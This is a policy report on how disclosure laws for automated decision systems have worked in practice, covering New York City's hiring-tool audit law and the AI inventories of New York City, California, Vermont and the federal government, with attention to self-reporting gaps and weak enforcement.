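Neither New Jersey's A5430 nor Washington's HB 1655 took effect, so nobody knows what companies and agencies would have written under them. The nearest evidence comes from New York City's law on hiring tools and from the lists that governments make of their own systems. Both have produced some useful documents. The main weakness of both is that the organization using a system usually decides whether it has to disclose it, and often nobody checks that decision.

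### What Local Law 144 requires

Since July 5, 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers employers and employment agencies that use software to screen applicants or choose people for promotion. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, must post a summary of the results on its website, and must tell candidates that it uses the software and which characteristics the software assesses.

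The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 40% of men and 25% of women, the ratio for women is 25/40, or 0.625. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.625 complies by publishing it, although discrimination law still applies. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

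### What 155 students found

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested how the law worked for job seekers. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and the LinkedIn and Indeed profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed any notice sent only to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything the students had missed.

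| Employers | Number | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The sample consisted mainly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The researchers also added employers from an earlier search for audits, which may have made the results look better than a purely random sample would have.

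The students often gave up after clicking through an average of 17 pages for a notice and 19 for an audit. Employers put the documents in page footers, career FAQs and drop-down menus, among privacy notices and diversity statements. The researchers had told the students to record anything that might plausibly be an audit, and only 31% of the documents they recorded were audits.

The audits they did find were mostly tables with little explanation, and the researchers judged that none would help a job seeker decide whether to apply. Only three of the notices mentioned the types of data the tool used. A candidate may ask for a different selection process, but the employer must provide one only if another law requires it, for instance because of a disability.

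### Why a missing audit may not be a violation

The law applies only if software "substantially assists or replaces" human judgment. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way. If two employers buy the same scoring tool, one that gives the score 40% of the weight and two interviews 30% each needs an audit, while one that gives the score 30% and the interviews 35% each does not. Applicants cannot see the weights, so they cannot tell which employer needs an audit.

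Wright and colleagues listed seven possible explanations for a missing document. Some would be violations and others would not.

| What may have happened | Would it break the law? |
|---|---|
| The employer uses no such tool | No |
| It decided that the law does not cover its tool | No, if it is right |
| It has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers its tool |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it already uses the tool |
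| It had an audit done but chose not to post it | Yes |
| It sent notices by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit |
| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Only if the posting is not "clear and conspicuous" |

The researchers use the term "null compliance" for a situation in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law. Eighteen audits would be an excellent result if 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but a terrible one if 200 did. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer had posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

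New Jersey's A5430 would have closed part of this gap, because it would have applied no matter how much weight a company gave to a score. But companies would still have decided whether their own systems were covered, and the state would have had no list of the companies that should have filed.

### Why nearly all the published ratios look good

The audits contained 386 impact ratios, and only nine were below 0.8. The tools may treat groups similarly, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. A low ratio could help a plaintiff in a discrimination case, while the fine for posting nothing is at most $547,500 a year if each day counts as one violation. A large employer might rationally prefer the fine, especially if it doesn't expect to be caught.

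The rules also let employers that use the same vendor's tool combine their data if each contributes its own, which can hide a disparity at one employer. Suppose one employer's tool selects 50 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.4. At the vendor's other customers, it selects 500 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women. The combined rates are 50% and about 47%, so the first employer can publish a ratio of 0.95.

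*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) identifies another weakness in the rules, which let an employer leave some past periods out of the data if it discloses the choice. According to the paper, the rules also largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools, and Wright and colleagues noted that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually examine the vendor's training data. A5430 had the same problem with licensed scores.

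Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, analyzed audits done under the law while building software to automate compliance for their auditing firm. They found problems with the reliability of the data, the groups covered and the impact ratio itself. Automation should make audits cheaper, but it will not fix those problems if employers supply the same poor data.

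### The state checks the city's work

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 through June 2025 "ineffective". The department had examined the public postings of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper.

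Complaints were not reaching the department either. When auditors called the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. The department had also failed to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office. The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including staff training and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools.

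The state's auditors found 17 potential problems where the city had found one, which suggests that low compliance and weak enforcement can each make the other harder to detect. Because the web pages were public, the auditors could look at the same ones as the city and see what it had missed. Under A5430, an outside group might have had nothing to check, although a state auditor might still have been able to get the files.

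### From 16 systems to 86 in New York City

Government inventories are the best available evidence on how Washington's HB 1655 might have worked, since agencies supply the information in both cases. New York City's list has grown from 16 systems at nine agencies to 86 tools at 19 agencies. New tools surely account for some of the increase, but the first list was probably also incomplete, since it is unlikely that only nine agencies in a city of eight million people used such software.

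The current list may be incomplete too. A 2026 state audit noted that the city relies on its agencies to report their own tools, according to City & State (2026). A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that the latest list had a record number of entries. That is progress, but it doesn't show how many tools are missing.

### California's zero

California's first inventory under AB 302 was less useful. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025) records that 198 of 204 state agencies answered the survey and none reported a high-risk system. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters (2025) that he knew only what agencies reported, and that it was up to them to interpret the law.

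Researchers Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson requested the underlying survey data and received a single spreadsheet with "no" entered for every agency, as they described in CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026). Yet at least two agencies that answered the survey had used automated systems. The corrections department had used COMPAS, which scores prisoners, for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). The unemployment agency had used a fraud detector that paused benefits for 600,000 people over the 2020 holidays.

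The second inventory, in June 2026, listed six high-risk systems in use:

- three corrections tools: COMPAS, a score predicting new arrests, and a system that recommends responses to parole violations
- two university tools, one that flags possible cheating in online exams and one that flags AI-written essays
- a fraud detector for unemployment claims

The legal definition had not changed between the two surveys, so the earlier count of zero was a reporting failure. The California Department of Technology attributed the higher count to more thorough checks, including meetings with agencies. But its *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) describes interviews only with agencies that had reported a high-risk system. After those interviews, six agencies withdrew seven systems. The department's method could therefore remove systems reported by mistake, but it would probably never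 find an agency that had wrongly reported having none.

Most of the withdrawals were reasonable, since traffic research and a cybersecurity tool don't decide anything about individuals. The withdrawal of a health agency's funding portal is more troubling, because one reason for it was that the portal determines eligibility without machine learning, statistics or data analytics. A system like MiDAS could be left out of the inventory for the same reason.

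Copeland and Glaberson name two other systems that they think California should have listed. One assesses home care for disabled people and, they write, has led to cuts in services, almost exactly as in the invented HourSet home care program. The other predicts the health risks of people on Medi-Cal, the state's public health insurance. So the count of six probably reflects both a narrow definition and incomplete reporting, and doesn't show that California uses only six such systems.

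### What California's entries tell a reader

The entries vary greatly in quality. The one for the arrest-prediction score would be useful to a prisoner's lawyer. It explains that the tool scores people from 1 to 5 based on factors such as age, gender and convictions, and that a score of 5 excludes someone from the state's community reentry programs. It also states that the corrections department cannot change an automated score, and that anyone who wants to appeal must go to the county that reported the criminal history.

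In its unusually frank entry for the essay detector, the university system acknowledges that outside studies found false accusations, especially against people who are not native English speakers. The entry gives no rate, but a student accused of cheating could still show it to a disciplinary panel. The exam-monitoring entry has no section on accuracy or bias, and most of its research section consists of points in the product's favor.

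Given what happened in Michigan, the entry for the unemployment fraud detector matters most. In it, the agency lists false positives among its accuracy measures but gives no figure. It promises a thorough analysis "if any biases were detected" but doesn't describe how it would detect them. It does state that a person reviews every result and that claimants can appeal to a judge.

None of the six entries gives an error rate, and the safeguards they list are mostly training courses, passwords and appeals. Reports under Washington's HB 1655 could easily have looked similar, but someone could have asked for the missing error rates during the public comment period.

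### Vermont's untested systems

Vermont's first inventory listed 11 systems, used for tasks such as identifying road signs, mapping land and detecting computer viruses. Nobody had tested any of them for bias, according to the Vermont Agency of Digital Services' *Report regarding Inventory of Artificial Intelligence Usage* (2022).

The agency asked the legislature to narrow the definition from automated decision systems to AI, because the wider term covered "numerous apps, algorithms, spreadsheets". It also considered bias tests irrelevant to some systems and suggested recording whether anyone monitors the results. Both points are fair for a road-sign detector, but the narrower definition could also exclude rule-based systems that affect people much more.

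By January 2024 the list had 16 tools, two of which directly affected residents, according to the Vermont Technology Alliance's *What Does Vermont's Public AI Inventory Reveal?*. The Vermont Agency of Digital Services' *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists 26. Nine of the original 11 systems remain, all still marked "not tested". Having to publish this every year has evidently not led the state to test them, though there is little reason to test most of them.

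Gen TAX, by contrast, scores tax returns for fraud and holds suspicious ones for later processing. Its vendor, FAST, was one of the two contractors that helped develop MiDAS. The software also follows fixed rules, which the entry again does not describe. The entry shows that nobody outside has tested the tool for bias, and it classifies the effect on residents as "indirect", although holding a return can delay a family's refund. Even so, the entry provides more information than Michigan's legislators had about MiDAS in 2013. A Vermont legislator who reads it knows the vendor's name and can ask how the rules work and how often the flags are wrong.

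Other entries suggest that officials copy text from year to year without much thought. Brainware, a program that sorts documents, was listed as "not yet in use" under capabilities in both 2022 and 2026. Several entries contain "nan", a placeholder that software often inserts in empty cells. Costs are also missing, although the first list included figures for a few systems.

None of the 26 entries appears to cover software that decides who gets public benefits. Vermont is a small state and may use fewer predictive tools than California, but it very likely uses software to calculate benefits. As in Washington, the number of entries depends heavily on what officials think they must report.

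### The 3,611 federal uses

The federal inventory has the opposite problem, with a total so large that it is hard to interpret. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses of AI at 56 agencies, of which 1,818 are deployed or in a pilot, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). This total can't be meaningfully compared with California's six because the federal list covers AI of all kinds, including chatbots and tools that summarize documents, while California's covers only high-risk decisions.

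Even the growth rate is uncertain, because sources disagree on the 2024 total. Global Government Forum puts it at 1,757, for an increase of 105%. ExecutiveGov puts it at roughly 2,133 across 41 agencies, for an increase of 69%, and attributes the growth partly to wider reporting. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, followed the same 11 agencies and found a rise from 571 uses in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Federal use is clearly growing fast, but some of the increase in the totals comes from more agencies reporting.

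The Justice Department says its inventory is incomplete because the law restricts what it can share, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*. Law enforcement made up 62% of the department's deployed uses, so the missing entries could well include some that greatly affect individuals.

Several agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 compliance deadline for high-impact systems, with some adding detail and some removing the "high-impact" label, according to FedScoop. Some removals may have been legitimate corrections, but the timing is suspicious. Agencies have a reason to avoid a label that triggers a duty. HB 1655 would have removed that incentive by requiring a report on every system, but it would also have produced many reports on trivial ones.

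### Who uses the documents, and what changes

Job seekers are the least likely to benefit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* concluded from the students' search that applicants can't be expected to find or use the documents required by Local Law 144. Wright and colleagues cite studies of other kinds of disclosure that support this, showing that notices help only some people in some circumstances and that reading the privacy notices a person encounters in a year would take hundreds of hours. They also cite studies of air pollution that found false data from outside auditors as well as companies.

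Journalists, researchers and, in New York, state auditors have made much better use of the documents. In 2025, CalMatters questioned California's report of zero systems, and a year later the state named six. The technology department credited its own improved checks, so the press coverage may not have caused the change, but the published figure gave reporters a specific claim to disprove.

There is less evidence that writing a document changes the system it describes. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated hiring tools elsewhere but, because of the law, not for New York City jobs. This effect isn't obviously good, since nobody has to measure the bias of the human recruiters who do the work instead. California's unemployment agency carried out a privacy assessment of its fraud detector, but the entry doesn't show what the assessment found or whether the agency changed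 anything. The state's cannabis regulator compared its packaging checker with human inspectors on hundreds of images during development and reported "very comparable results", but gave no figures.

Copeland and Glaberson think transparency laws are the wrong approach. They argue that such laws are premised on agencies using these systems, and that they build an expensive bureaucracy that makes this use seem normal. Their criticism of AB 302's self-reporting is convincing, but their wider argument is less so, because a state that wanted to ban certain systems would also have to find out which ones its agencies use. An agency that answers "no" on an inventory could give the same answer under a ban. Under either kind of law, someone would need the power to inspect contracts and software at agencies that report nothing.
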